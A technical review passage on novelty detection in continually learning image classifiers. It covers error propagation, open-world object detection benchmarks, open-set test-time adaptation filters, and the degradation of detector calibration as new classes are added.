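*Exploring the Tradeoff Between Diversity and Discrimination for Continuous Category Discovery* (2025) describes how errors accumulate when mistakes in discovering classes at one stage affect the pseudo-labels at later stages. To limit this, its method freezes the network that computes the features and processes the new classes from several stages together.

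Good decisions can also reinforce each other. According to *Happy* (2024), better clustering of new classes helps a model learn the old ones, and remembering the old classes gives the model better features for clustering new ones. The system in *Learning After Model Deployment* (2025) deliberately uses such feedback, taking examples of new classes that it has found but not yet learned well and using them to detect more new inputs.

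Forgetting can also introduce errors. *Continual Novelty Detection* (Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, 2021) separates inputs the model still recognises from inputs it used to recognise but now gets wrong. If a camera's model forgets zebras and its detector starts to flag them, the system could learn zebras again as a new species. Even a correct update changes the detector, because adding classes alters the scale of the classifier's outputs (*TOOD*, 2026).

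### The theorems of Kim and colleagues

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Continual Learning*, proved that a model's ability to learn classes in batches depends on detection. They call each batch of classes a task. To classify a photograph, the model has to identify the right task and then the right class within it:

P(class j of task k | x) = P(class j | task k, x) × P(task k | x)

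The researchers measure performance by cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. This p is the product of the probability given to the correct task and the probability given to the correct answer within that task, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. If the loss within the task is at most ε and the loss from identifying the task is at most δ, the total loss is at most ε + δ.

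Identifying the task is a form of novelty detection. Suppose that each task has a detector that estimates the probability that an input belongs to it, and treats the classes of all other tasks as new. Dividing each estimate by the sum of all the estimates gives a probability for each task. The theorem allows each detector to have a different loss. If every detector has a loss of at most δ and there are T tasks, its bound simplifies to:

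total loss ≤ ε + T(e^δ − 1)

With a detection loss of 0.05, each task adds about 0.051 to the detection term, which is therefore about 0.51 for 10 tasks and 5.1 for 100.

A detection loss of 0.05 means the right task's detector gives a probability of at least 95%, and every other detector gives at most 5%. For 10 tasks, the bound guarantees that the right task gets a probability of at least 60%. For 100 tasks, it guarantees only 0.6%, less than the 1% from treating all tasks as equally likely.

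The bound is loose. Calculated directly, the worst case gives the right task a probability of 68% with 10 tasks and 16% with 100. Even so, the probability falls steeply, because with 100 tasks the 99 wrong detectors at 5% each total far more than the right one at 95%. The right task is still the most probable in this case, so a large loss doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer.

Good detection is also necessary. If a classifier of all the classes has a total loss of at most η, then adding up its probabilities for the classes in any one task gives a detector for that task with a loss of at most η.

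Kim and colleagues extend these results from telling learned tasks apart to recognizing new inputs. They add an output, "new", whose probability is proportional to the product of every detector's probability that the input is not from its task. Suppose each detector gives a leopard a 95% probability of not belonging to its task, which leaves 0.05 for each known task. With 10 tasks, the product is 0.60, far above 0.05. But the product shrinks with every added task and falls below 0.05 once there are 59. The model would then assign the leopard to a known task, although every detector had rejected it.

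Kim and colleagues' theorems describe a finished model. Kim and colleagues do not analyse the training process that produces it, and they assume that each task comes with its training data. They write that any detection error will propagate to the learning phase, but their bound can't be used to estimate how much damage 40 leopards in the serval class would cause.

The theorems also do not imply that every method of improving detection will improve learning. A good classifier must contain good detectors for its own tasks, but a technique that produces a better detector can still make the classifier worse. Kim and colleagues combined existing protections against forgetting with a strong detector and outperformed strong baselines. But *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025), a large benchmark of such combinations, found that methods that changed the training or added a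 calibration step often improved detection but worsened learning.

### The missing link in most experiments

In most experiments, the detector's flags have no effect on what the system learns. Kim and colleagues supply the training data for every task and leave live detection and labelling to future work. Aljundi and colleagues also say that their new training data do not depend on the detector's results.

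Jafarzadeh and colleagues criticise earlier tests of open-world learning, including their own laboratory's, for giving the system correct labels for all new images, even those its detector had missed. A leopard that the detector mistook for a serval would still enter training labelled as a leopard, which makes the results look unrealistically good. One of the tests was also flawed because the network that computed the features had already trained on the classes presented as new.

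Recent work still separates detection from learning. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) evaluates the detector just before each learning step, using test images from the next task as new inputs. The model then learns the task from a prepared training set, which would be the same even if the detector had missed every image. This evaluation measures how well one model can both detect and learn, but not how its detection errors affect later classes.

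The omission has practical reasons. Kim and colleagues point out that a system generally can't name new classes or check its flags without people. People would provide only a few labelled examples at a time, which makes learning difficult. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022) proposes a test for video systems in which researchers can vary how much feedback the learner receives. Its baseline systems could perform the separate subtasks together, but it was difficult for any of them to do well at all of the subtasks.

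In the camera-trap study by Miao and colleagues, photographs of new categories that the detector missed did enter training, labelled as old categories. The updated model still performed well, so some misses are tolerable. But people labelled every flagged photograph, so false alarms could not create false classes.

### Open-world object detection

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and names it. Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021) introduced a version of this task in *Towards Open World Object Detection*, in which the model also marks unfamiliar objects as "unknown" and learns them when labels become available. They found that identifying unknown objects reduced confusion between classes as the model learned more classes.

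In the formal version of the task, a person labels the unknown objects that the detector has found, as *Open World Object Detection* (2024), a survey, explains. In practice, the standard benchmark divides 80 classes into four tasks of 20 and supplies labelled training images for each, regardless of what the detector found. It still measures the errors that a closed loop would pass on. Researchers report two main figures:

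- Unknown recall is the share of unknown objects around which the detector draws an accurate box labelled "unknown". The usual standard of accuracy is that the overlap between the drawn box and the correct one covers at least half of their combined area.
- Absolute open-set error (A-OSE) is the number of times that the detector gives an unknown object the name of a known class.

In *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection*, Pershouse, Miller and colleagues (2023) introduced OW-RCNN, a detector that raised unknown recall by 16 to 21 percentage points over the best earlier system in their comparison. They also tested a simple baseline, an ordinary Faster R-CNN detector that treats any answer with a confidence below 0.2 as unknown. The table also includes Zhang and colleagues' detector, NEST, and a 2025 detector from their comparison, PROB+OWOBJ. Each cell gives the results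 after the first, second and third tasks.

| Detector | Unknown recall | A-OSE |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with a threshold (2023) | 17.9%, 13.9%, 19.2% | 3,925; 1,515; 990 |
| OW-RCNN (2023) | 37.7%, 39.9%, 43.0% | 6,957; 2,487; 1,820 |
| PROB+OWOBJ (2025) | 23.6%, 23.8%, 25.1% | 3,102; 4,032; 821 |
| NEST (2026) | 43.5%, 31.0%, 36.4% | 4,376; 1,868; 1,263 |

NEST had the highest recall in its paper's comparison, but that comparison did not include OW-RCNN, whose older figures are higher for the second and third tasks. The detectors may have kept different numbers of boxes, so these figures don't establish which is better.

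A system that finds more unknown objects may also misname more of them. The simple baseline had lower recall than OW-RCNN but made fewer open-set errors in all three tasks. When Pershouse and colleagues added to their own system the components that find unknown objects, recall in the first task rose from zero to 37.6%, but A-OSE also rose, from 6,510 to 7,061. But the two measures can improve together. *REAL-OW* (2026) reports the highest recall and the lowest A-OSE among the systems it compares.

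A-OSE also depends on how many unknown objects there are, and classes stop being unknown as the detector learns them. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) therefore divides the count by the number of unknown objects. The first task has 15,704 unknown objects, so NEST's 4,376 errors amount to about 28 per 100. *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* (2026) reports two errors in the first two tasks and none in the third on a collection of aerial images, but those raw counts are not comparable with the ones in the table.

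Recall has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't penalise false alarms. A detector could find almost every unknown object by covering the image with a dense grid of boxes and labelling them all "unknown". In a system that learned from its own flags, every surplus box would go into the buffer. Most systems keep 100 boxes per image, but Zhang and colleagues found that the public code for one keeps up to 10,000. They therefore compared NEST with two older detectors, each time limiting NEST to the number of "unknown" boxes the older detector had produced. NEST still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects.

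An object detector can also lose an unknown object without misnaming it. Zhang and colleagues traced what happened to all 15,704 unknown objects. A version of their detector with labels only for known classes drew accurate boxes around 67.3% of them but gave all of these known names. Adding a "not known" label almost eliminated this problem, but the detector then assigned higher confidence to patches of background labeled "not known" than to real objects. Background therefore filled most of the 100 places in its ranking. The detector lost 61.1% of the unknown objects at this stage and kept only 0.52%. When NEST instead ranked boxes by how well they seemed to fit an object, it found 43.5%.

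Lost objects can affect training too. Training images are labelled only for the current task's classes, and Pershouse and colleagues point out that the unlabelled areas may contain unknown objects or objects from earlier tasks. A detector trained on these areas may learn to treat real objects as background. OW-RCNN excludes an area from training if it confidently recognises an earlier class there. Other systems train on their own predictions. *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* (2026) gives pseudo-labels to likely unknown objects and filters out noisy detections. In such systems, detection errors change the model, even though the benchmark supplies the labels for the next set of classes.

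The test may also be easier when objects from the new classes appear unlabelled in the training images. Wan and colleagues built a benchmark in which new classes appear only after training. One version of their detector found 3.9%, 4.8% and 6.1% of unknown objects in the first three tasks. They also trained their models from scratch on fewer images, so the absence of new classes from the training images probably explains only part of the difference from other benchmarks.

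### Continual category discovery

Continual category discovery comes closer to the full loop of detecting novelty and learning from it. A system first learns some labelled classes and then receives batches of unlabelled images. In the harder "generalised" version, each batch mixes known and new classes. The system sorts the images, gives the new classes pseudo-labels and trains on the result, so its errors affect the final model.

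The pseudo-labels can be poor. *Freeze and Cluster* (2025) compared simple clustering with an older method that trains a classifier on its own pseudo-labels. On bird species, clustering scored 71.4%, 70.8% and 64.0% for label quality over three stages, while the older method scored 41.7%, 46.0% and 45.0%. On car models, neither method exceeded 36%. The paper suggests that noise in the older method's classifier degrades its labels, which would be harmful feedback because the classifier trains on those labels.

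Dai and Chauhan (2025), in *Continual Generalized Category Discovery*, distinguish two sources of wrong pseudo-labels, which are images of known classes mixed in with the new ones and mistakes by the clustering algorithm. Their system tries to correct the labels before it finishes learning:

1. Cluster the unlabelled images and give each cluster a provisional label.
2. Estimate the average and spread of the features in each cluster.
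3. Compare every image with these provisional classes and with the stored descriptions of the old ones.
4. Move each image to the class that fits it best.

A zebra in a mixed cluster should fit the stored zebra class better than it fits the cluster, so it returns to that class. This relies on accurate descriptions of the old classes. If earlier misses have broadened the serval class, the same step could move leopards into it.

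In a test that began with labels for 10% of the classes and continued for nine sessions, the system finished with 67.86% accuracy, compared with 38.55% for the best earlier method. The two systems differ in several ways, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of relabelling alone. The main method also assumes the number of new classes in each session is known, although Dai and Chauhan provide an extension that estimates it.

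Another approach is to postpone classifying ambiguous images. Xiong, Lai and Wang (2026), in *Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery*, put them in temporary categories so that the model can learn from them without treating them as examples of a known class or a newly discovered one.

Jafarzadeh and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about the detector's role. They paired each of seven learning methods with three detectors and tested them on their four kinds of ImageNet stream. Softmax confidence produced a higher overall score than energy in all 28 comparisons, but the size of the difference varied. With one learner, softmax and energy scored 0.552 and 0.466 respectively when there were 5 new classes, and 0.429 and 0.419 when there were 50.

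They also varied how finely the clustering algorithm divided the flagged images. Switching from the finest grouping to the next coarser one made no statistically significant difference. With only two settings compared, this doesn't show that the number of clusters never matters.

Even the comparison of detectors doesn't isolate the effect of errors on learning, because each detection error directly lowers the overall score, whether or not it changes what is learned about any class. A cleaner experiment would use each detector to select training data for the same learner, then test the resulting classifiers without the detectors on the same labelled images.

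## Models that adapt to unlabelled inputs as they arrive

Research on test-time adaptation comes close to such an experiment. A deployed model adjusts some of its weights on each incoming batch, without labels, and researchers measure how well it classifies the known inputs. The aim is to cope with covariate shift, such as fog or a dirty lens, so the model never gains a new class. But many of these systems use a novelty detector to choose what the model learns from, so researchers can swap the detector and see how that affects the classifier.

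### Learning by becoming more confident

*Tent* (2020) introduced the method that most later work builds on. It changes the model to lower the average entropy of its predictions on each batch. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is and is defined as H = −Σ p_c log p_c, where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely.

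According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), Tent updates only a few of the network's weights, all in its batch normalisation layers. These layers subtract each feature's average over the batch, divide by its spread, and then apply a learned scale and shift. Tent takes the averages and spreads from the incoming batch and adjusts the scales and shifts to reduce entropy.

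For example, a classifier might give a photograph of a zebra in fog a probability of 0.6 for zebra, 0.3 for serval and 0.1 for buffalo, so the entropy H is 0.90. To lower it, gradient descent changes each class's logit in proportion to p(log p + H), where p is the class's probability. With a step size of 1, the three logits change by +0.23, −0.09 and −0.14. The probabilities become 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08, and the entropy falls to 0.81. A real update changes the logits indirectly, through the scales and shifts, so it also affects the model's predictions for other photographs.

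This helps as long as most of the model's guesses are right. If the photograph shows a leopard and the classifier gives serval a probability of 0.6, the same step raises it to 0.68, although none of the three labels is correct. *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Gao, Zhang and Liu, 2024) describes two ways that inputs from new classes cause damage. They distort the averages and spreads that the model uses to process the whole batch, and training the model to be confident about them removes the difference in confidence that a detector could use to find them.

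The model can also collapse, because the easiest way to reach zero entropy is to give every input the same label with complete certainty. Many methods therefore minimise the average entropy minus λH(p̄), where H(p̄) is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch and λ is a constant. If a model is certain that one photograph shows a zebra and another a serval, each prediction has zero entropy but their average has an entropy of 0.69. If it is certain that both show zebras, the average also has zero entropy, so the extra term favours the first result.

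### A detector that prevents learning

In an open-world learner, a flag can start learning. In test-time adaptation, a flag usually prevents it. The detector should admit the zebra in fog, which the model needs to learn from, and keep out the leopard. A miss makes the model more confident that leopards are servals, and a false alarm wastes a useful photograph. Researchers have tried several filters:

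- EATA, from *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022), admits only inputs with low entropy and skips those that resemble earlier ones. In one test, skipping the redundant inputs cut the number used for training from 26,694 to 19,121, with a comparable error rate. If the entropy threshold is too low, the model has too little to learn from. If it is too high, unreliable inputs produce harmful updates.
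- SAR, from *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), also drops high-entropy inputs, but some of the remaining ones can still produce large, noisy gradients. It therefore looks for weights at which small changes barely affect the entropy, so that a bad update does less damage. A later extension, *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), reports that the combination kept adaptation stable in all but a few cases, such as images with added snow or frost.
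- OSTTA, from Lee, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, compares the adapted model with the original. It skips an input if the adapted model has become less confident in the original model's answer. Correct predictions tend to push the weights in a consistent direction, so confidence in wrong answers often falls even though training tries to raise it.
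- UniEnt, from Gao and colleagues, uses the original model to measure how closely each input resembles its nearest known class. It sorts the inputs into two groups, then minimises entropy for the apparently known group and maximises it for the apparently new one. The model should thus learn to be unsure about leopards. A false alarm is more harmful here, because it trains the model to be unsure about a zebra.

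A low-entropy filter can select the wrong inputs for training. *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2025) follows earlier work in using an entropy threshold of 0.4 × log C for C classes, which is 0.44 for three classes. In the three-class example used earlier to compare detector scores, the zebra at dusk has an entropy of 0.70 and the leopard 0.06, so the filter would exclude the zebra and keep the leopard for training.

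### Mixing new classes into the stream

Lee and colleagues ran the first experiments on adaptation with new classes in the stream. Their known inputs were CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of distortion, and their new inputs were house numbers distorted in the same ways. Each batch contained equal numbers of both. One round covered all 15 distortions, and long runs repeated the round 50 times without resetting the model. The table gives error rates on the known inputs only. SWR is an adaptation method that updates all the weights.

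| System | 1 round, no new inputs | 1 round, half new | 50 rounds, no new inputs | 50 rounds, half new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.3% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| New averages and spreads only | 14.5% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 15.7% |
| Tent | 12.6% | 27.8% | 45.8% | 85.2% |
| Tent with the OSTTA filter | 12.4% | 14.9% | 14.1% | 15.8% |
| SWR | 10.8% | 29.3% | 10.2% | 90.6% |
| SWR with the OSTTA filter | 10.7% | 27.5% | 10.1% | 72.6% |

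Random guessing among ten classes gives 90% errors. Tent deteriorated over 50 rounds even without new classes, because it also trains on its own wrong predictions for known ones. SWR shows the harm from new classes more clearly, since it stayed accurate for 50 rounds without them and fell to chance with them. The filter worked for Tent but not for SWR.

Filtering kept Tent from collapsing, but after 50 rounds with new classes, Tent was no longer better than a model that only recalculated its averages and spreads, without learning. Both had an error rate of 40.5%, averaged over three datasets.

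The share of new inputs also affects accuracy on known ones. In tests by Lee, Lee and Lee on distorted CIFAR-100 images, a model without adaptation got 53.3% of the known inputs right. Tent got 42.0% right when a fifth of the stream was new and 20.8% when half was, while UniEnt only fell from 60.9% to 59.2%. Gao and colleagues report 54.7% for Tent in almost the same test with half the inputs new, so these figures depend on implementation details and are safer to compare within a paper than between papers.

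Even the lowest shares of new-class inputs in these experiments are high for a camera in the field. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) varied the share from 10% to 90%. An unfiltered model might tolerate leopards if they appear in 1% of photographs, but these results can't confirm that. The new classes also stay new throughout, so a house number still has no label in the fiftieth round. The experiments therefore don't test what happens after a system creates a false class or splits a real one.

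New classes that resemble the known ones seem to do less harm. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) compared CIFAR-10 streams containing house numbers with streams containing everyday objects from CIFAR-100. Tent's best accuracy on known inputs was 87.9% with no new classes, 87.2% with the objects and 85.3% with the house numbers. UniEnt improved from 83.8% to 85.6% when the objects were present. Li and Shelhamer suggest that what a model learns about distortion from similar objects may transfer to the known classes. They reset the model after each kind of distortion, which may be one reason Tent lost so little accuracy compared with the earlier experiment.

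Near novelty, which is the hardest to detect, may therefore be the least harmful to this kind of learner. It can still harm class discovery, because leopards mistaken for servals become part of the serval class. Harm here also means only lost accuracy on known inputs, and a model can classify zebras perfectly while labelling every leopard a serval.

The effect of new inputs also depends on the type of network. With a batch-normalised network on distorted ImageNet photographs, SAR's accuracy fell from 29.6% to 18.4% as the share of new inputs rose from 25% to 75%. With group normalisation, it fell from 35.3% to 28.7%. With a vision transformer that uses layer normalisation, it rose slightly, from 54.4% to 55.6%. Group and layer normalisation calculate averages separately for each input, so new inputs can't distort them for the rest of the batch. The transformer also differs in other ways,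 so normalisation may not explain all of its stability.

### When the filter changes with the model

Lee, Lee and Lee compared filters that used different versions of the same model. In a stream of distorted CIFAR-100 images and pictures of textures, UniEnt's filter treated more than half of the known images as new because it relies on the original model, which had never adapted to the distortions.

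A filter based on the adapting model was accurate for about 300 batches, then deteriorated. When it wrongly flagged a known image, training made the model less confident about such images, so the filter became more likely to flag the next one. A filter based on a slowly updated average of the model's weights was more stable but slower to adjust to a new distortion. The researchers therefore combined the filters. Their system maximises entropy on an image only if both filters flag it, and skips the image if only the adapting model's filter does.

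They measured the effect on accuracy in a stream of CIFAR-100 images and house numbers:

| Filter | Accuracy on known images |
|---|---|
| None | 20.8% |
| Adapting model | 26.3% |
| Averaged model | 55.8% |
| Both | 58.3% |

Switching from the adapting model to the averaged one raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points. This accuracy covers only the classification of known images, so the gain reflects how each filter affected what the model learned. Experiments on class discovery rarely isolate that effect.

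Errors that make the filter less accurate may do more harm than a larger number of errors that don't affect it. Despite its many false alarms, UniEnt reached 57.0% accuracy in the stream with textures, compared with 53.3% for no adaptation and 22.9% for unfiltered Tent. Its filter never changes, so bad updates to the model can't make the filter less accurate.

None of the filters reliably separates known from new inputs. Li and Shelhamer found that UniEnt's filter excluded 77.0% of house numbers, OSTTA's excluded 52.6% and SAR's excluded only 9.0%, although they ran SAR with batch normalisation, which it was not designed for. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, searched for the best possible thresholds on entropy and energy, but even these sorted only 60% to 76% of inputs correctly across four datasets.

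With so many errors, UniEnt's opposing objectives interfere with each other, since the model learns to be confident about some new inputs and unsure about some known ones. Zhao and colleagues also found that minimising entropy enlarges the features of every input, which makes new inputs harder to distinguish. Their method, ROSETTA, aligns the features of apparently known inputs with their class's typical direction and shrinks the features of apparently new ones instead of maximising their entropy. With Tent on CIFAR-100, it raised UniEnt's AUROC from 0.893 to 0.915, but its accuracy only from 59.1% to 59.4%.

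Hu and colleagues did not find that advantage over UniEnt. In their comparison, ROSETTA averaged an AUROC of 0.860 on the two CIFAR datasets, and UniEnt averaged 0.901. Their own method, UAPA, reached 0.947 by combining similarity to known classes with a separate measure of uncertainty. But when the new classes came from the same dataset as the known ones, UAPA's AUROC was only 0.643, the highest of the 11 systems they compared.

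### Collapse and resets

Another way to limit the damage is to restore earlier weights. SAR includes a recovery scheme that does this, but in tests with one input at a time it activated for only one network, where it raised average accuracy from 55.7% to 56.4%. A simpler method, RDumb, resets the whole model to its initial state at fixed intervals.

Each reset also discards what the model has learned about current conditions. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports large drops in accuracy immediately after RDumb's resets. A fixed interval can be too short or too long, according to *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026). That paper's method resets the model only when a warning measure departs from its long-term average, and resets more layers when the risk of collapse is higher.

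Resetting the model limits how long errors can accumulate, but the next batch can still contain new classes. RDumb's original experiments covered only common distortions, so they don't show how often a model would need resetting if the stream contained new classes.

A system can avoid the problem by not adapting its classifier. *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that adapting models often did worse than a frozen one when the stream contained inputs from outside the known classes. Its method, AdaND, freezes the classifier and trains only a separate detector, using the frozen model's outputs as pseudo-labels. It also adds random noise to the stream during training, so that the detector doesn't learn to flag known inputs when no new ones arrive. Freezing the classifier protects it from the detector's mistakes but also prevents it from learning to recognise zebras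 in fog.

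## Keeping a detector calibrated while the model changes

An open-world learner has to update its classifier to add classes. Each update changes the features and logits that the novelty detector uses to compute its scores, so a detector that worked when a camera's classifier covered fifty species may stop working when it covers sixty. Sometimes the scores keep their order but move up or down, so the old threshold no longer fits. In a more serious failure, known inputs no longer score as more familiar than new ones, and no threshold works well.

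The table shows both failures with invented scores. A higher score means more familiar, and the detector flags anything below 10.

| Illustration | Three zebras (known) | Two leopards (new) | AUROC | Errors at a threshold of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 18, 16, 14 | 8, 6 | 1.0 | None |
| Every score falls by 8 | 10, 8, 6 | 0, −2 | 1.0 | 2 false alarms |
| Only the zebras' scores fall, by 9 | 9, 7, 5 | 8, 6 | 0.5 | 3 false alarms |

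In the second row, adding 8 to every score or lowering the threshold to 2 removes the errors. In the third row, adding 9 to every score gives zebras at 18, 16 and 14 and leopards at 17 and 15, so half the pairs are still in the wrong order. No single rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can fix this, because AUROC depends only on that order.

FPR95 doesn't reveal an outdated threshold either, because each calculation sets a new threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs. A benchmark that reports only AUROC and FPR95 could therefore show no change while a camera still using its old threshold flags most zebras.

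### OOD forgetting

*TOOD* (July 2026) gives the name "OOD forgetting" to the loss of ranking and measures it for each task, or batch of classes:

Dᵢ = AUROC for task i just after learning it − AUROC for task i after the final task

Each AUROC compares test images from task i with new inputs that belong to none of the tasks. For example, a fall from 0.90 to 0.55 gives a Dᵢ of 0.35. Dᵢ would be zero in the second row of the table.

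The researchers divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes and trained a network with iCaRL, a method that stores and replays old images. At the end, the network still classified images from the first task accurately, but the energy score's AUROC on them had fallen by 35 points. They reverse the sign of energy so that a higher score means a more familiar input. The first task's images averaged about 18 just after training and about 6 at the end, while new inputs stayed between 6 and 8. The known inputs now scored about the same as the new ones, as in the third row of the table.

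Accuracy therefore gives little warning of the problem. The researchers also compared learning methods by how far the features of old images drifted during training. Methods with more drift lost more accuracy (r = 0.88, p < 0.001), but the correlation between drift and OOD forgetting was not statistically significant (r = 0.365, p = 0.27). These values imply about eleven methods, too few for a correlation below about 0.6 to be significant, so a moderate link remains possible.

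Other benchmarks also found that more accurate methods can be worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* tested more than 450 combinations of learning method and detector on CIFAR-100. In its ten-task test, DynamicER averaged 59.6% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.583 with softmax confidence. LwF averaged only 45.6% accuracy but had a higher AUROC, 0.613.

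In *OpenCIL*, Miao, Pang and colleagues (2024) combined four learning methods with 15 detectors. With iCaRL, AUROC fell quickly over the first few tasks and then levelled off at a low value, while accuracy kept falling. They suggest that once a model has forgotten a class to a certain degree, further forgetting does little to make that class harder to tell from new inputs. When the models learned ImageNet in batches of 100 classes, AUROC averaged between 0.66 and 0.69 over all detectors and stages, depending on the learning method.

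### The confidence gap and manifold crowding

*TOOD* attributes OOD forgetting to two mechanisms. The first, the confidence gap, affects scores computed from logits. Training on new classes raises their logits, and the logits of older classes shrink by comparison. Replay trains the network to score "zebra" above the other labels for a zebra photograph, but it doesn't control the size of the logits.

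In the three-class example used earlier to compare scores, the zebra in daylight had logits of 10, 2 and 1, which give a sign-reversed energy of 10. If an update lowers each logit by 7, they become 3, −5 and −6. The classifier still predicts "zebra" with the same softmax probability, but the energy score falls to 3, so a leopard that scores 5 would look more familiar than the zebra.

Miao and colleagues similarly found that their models were often less confident about images of old classes than about new inputs. When the models mistook a new input for a known class, they were more confident if that class was recent. Recent classes dominate each round of training because the system stores only a few images of each old class.

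Manifold crowding affects distance-based scores because, as a model learns more classes, their features fill space that used to be empty. Suppose the camera has learned servals, which average 0 on some feature, but not leopards, which average 10. If it then learns cheetahs, which average 7, the distance from the average leopard to the nearest known class falls from 10 to 3, even though the features of servals and leopards haven't changed. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the median distance from a new input to its nearest known one fell about 28% over five tasks, from 2.20 to 1.59, while the features of the old classes drifted little.

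Distance scores can also fail because the old classes' features move. Aljundi and colleagues point out that the class averages used by the Mahalanobis score become outdated if the system computes them once and keeps training the network. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, softmax confidence, energy and other simple scores computed from the model's outputs were the most reliable across learning methods, while the Mahalanobis score was usually much worse. The Mahalanobis score did best with iCaRL, which also classifies images by comparing them with class averages.

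### Correcting each task separately

The method proposed in *TOOD* reduces the confidence gap without retraining the model:

1. Calculate a separate energy for each task, E_t(x) = log Σ e^(f_c), where the sum covers only the classes c that arrived in task t.
2. Run a few stored images from each task through the current model, and let μ_t be the average of E_t over the images from task t.
3. Add μ_latest − μ_t to E_t, so that typical members of every task get about the same energy.
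4. Use the highest corrected energy as the input's score.

For example, if members of an old task now have an average energy of 6 and members of the latest task average 18, the correction adds 12 to every old-task energy.

| Illustration | Old-task energy | Latest-task energy | Score before correction | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra (known, old task) | 6 | 2 | 6.0 | 18 |
| Leopard (new) | 1 | 7 | 7.0 | 13 |

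The leopard's score rises by only 6 because its highest energy came from the latest task. The correction can therefore change the ranking, which a single rescaling of the final score cannot do. But if the leopard had an old-task energy of 6.5, the correction would raise its score to 18.5, above the zebra's.

A second version uses medians instead of averages and also equalises the spread of the tasks' energies. In the main experiments, both versions add a bonus of half the gap between the two highest corrected energies, since a known input usually matches one task much better than the others. Test images don't need task labels, but the method requires a record of which classes arrived together and some stored images. On CIFAR-10, its performance stabilised with between 50 and 100 stored images in total.

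The table gives AUROCs, averaged over every task and stage, for the version that uses averages. DER, iCaRL, BiC and WA all replay stored images, and BiC and WA also rebalance the outputs for old and new classes. The ImageNet figures come from a single training run per method.

| Learning method | CIFAR-10, energy | CIFAR-10, corrected | ImageNet, energy | ImageNet, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
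| DER | 0.612 | 0.693 | 0.702 | 0.714 |
| BiC | 0.672 | 0.716 | 0.592 | 0.652 |
| WA | 0.781 | 0.783 | 0.701 | 0.657 |
| iCaRL | 0.659 | 0.665 | not tested | not tested |

WA already keeps its outputs on a stable scale, so the correction helped it little on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with 100 tasks, the correction made WA 4.4 points worse. The gain for iCaRL was also small, although the example of the 35-point loss came from iCaRL. The correction recovered most of that loss on the first task, so the example is a better guide to how the correction works than to how much it helps on average.

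The size of the confidence gap seems to predict the correction's benefit better than the balance of accuracy between tasks does. In a test with a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, WA and DER both had about 86% accuracy on the latest task and at most 30% on older ones. The correction raised WA's AUROC from 0.609 to 0.683 but barely changed DER's, which went from 0.628 to 0.627.

Sometimes a different score works as well as a correction. Softmax confidence, which is unaffected by such shifts, reached 0.690 with DER on CIFAR-10 without correction, almost the same as corrected energy. With iCaRL on CIFAR-100, it reached 0.615, while the two corrected versions reached 0.584 and 0.589.

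Adjustments of this kind do not repair manifold crowding. One experiment tested the two mechanisms separately on an artificial dataset of 16 clusters on a sphere, with new inputs at its centre. When the classifier gained outputs but the data stayed the same, the correction raised AUROC by up to 5.1 points. When the clusters overlapped instead, AUROC fell to about 0.5 and the correction recovered essentially none of the loss. On real images, applying the same kind of adjustment to feature distances lowered AUROC by 0.76 points.

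This is because the correction shifts distances without changing the features. If a leopard and a cheetah have nearly the same features, they are also at nearly the same distance from the cheetah class, and shifting that distance moves both scores by the same amount. Separating the two animals again would require changing the features, which the researchers leave to future work.

### Bias against older classes

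Both the confidence gap and the imbalance in the training data suggest that detectors do worst on the oldest classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (October 2026) found this pattern in models with a frozen, pretrained feature extractor and no stored images. After training on a series of tasks, it treated each earlier task in turn as the known data. FPR95 was considerably higher for old tasks than for recent ones.

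Their remedy is a classifier called TA-KAN, which gives older classes sharper boundaries. It passes each feature value z through a row of bell-shaped curves, each of which responds most strongly at its centre c:

response = exp(−(z − c)² / (2(αs)²))

Here, s is the spacing between centres and α sets the width. With five tasks, α rises in equal steps from 0.5 for the oldest to 1 for the newest. For a value one spacing away from a centre, the response is e^(−0.5) = 0.61 with the newest task's width and e^(−2) = 0.14 with the oldest's. An input just outside an old class should therefore produce a weaker response. The model estimates which task the input most resembles and uses that task's width. The full method also multiplies the softmax confidence by a measure of how well the input matches its nearest task.

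The experiments compared TA-KAN with a similar classifier that uses the same width for every task. CUB-200 contains photographs of 200 bird species, many of which differ only in small details. ImageNet-R shows objects as cartoons, sketches, graffiti and origami.

| Test | FPR95, one width | FPR95, full method | Accuracy, one width | Accuracy, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200, five tasks | 59.65% | 48.73% | 81.55% | 80.86% |
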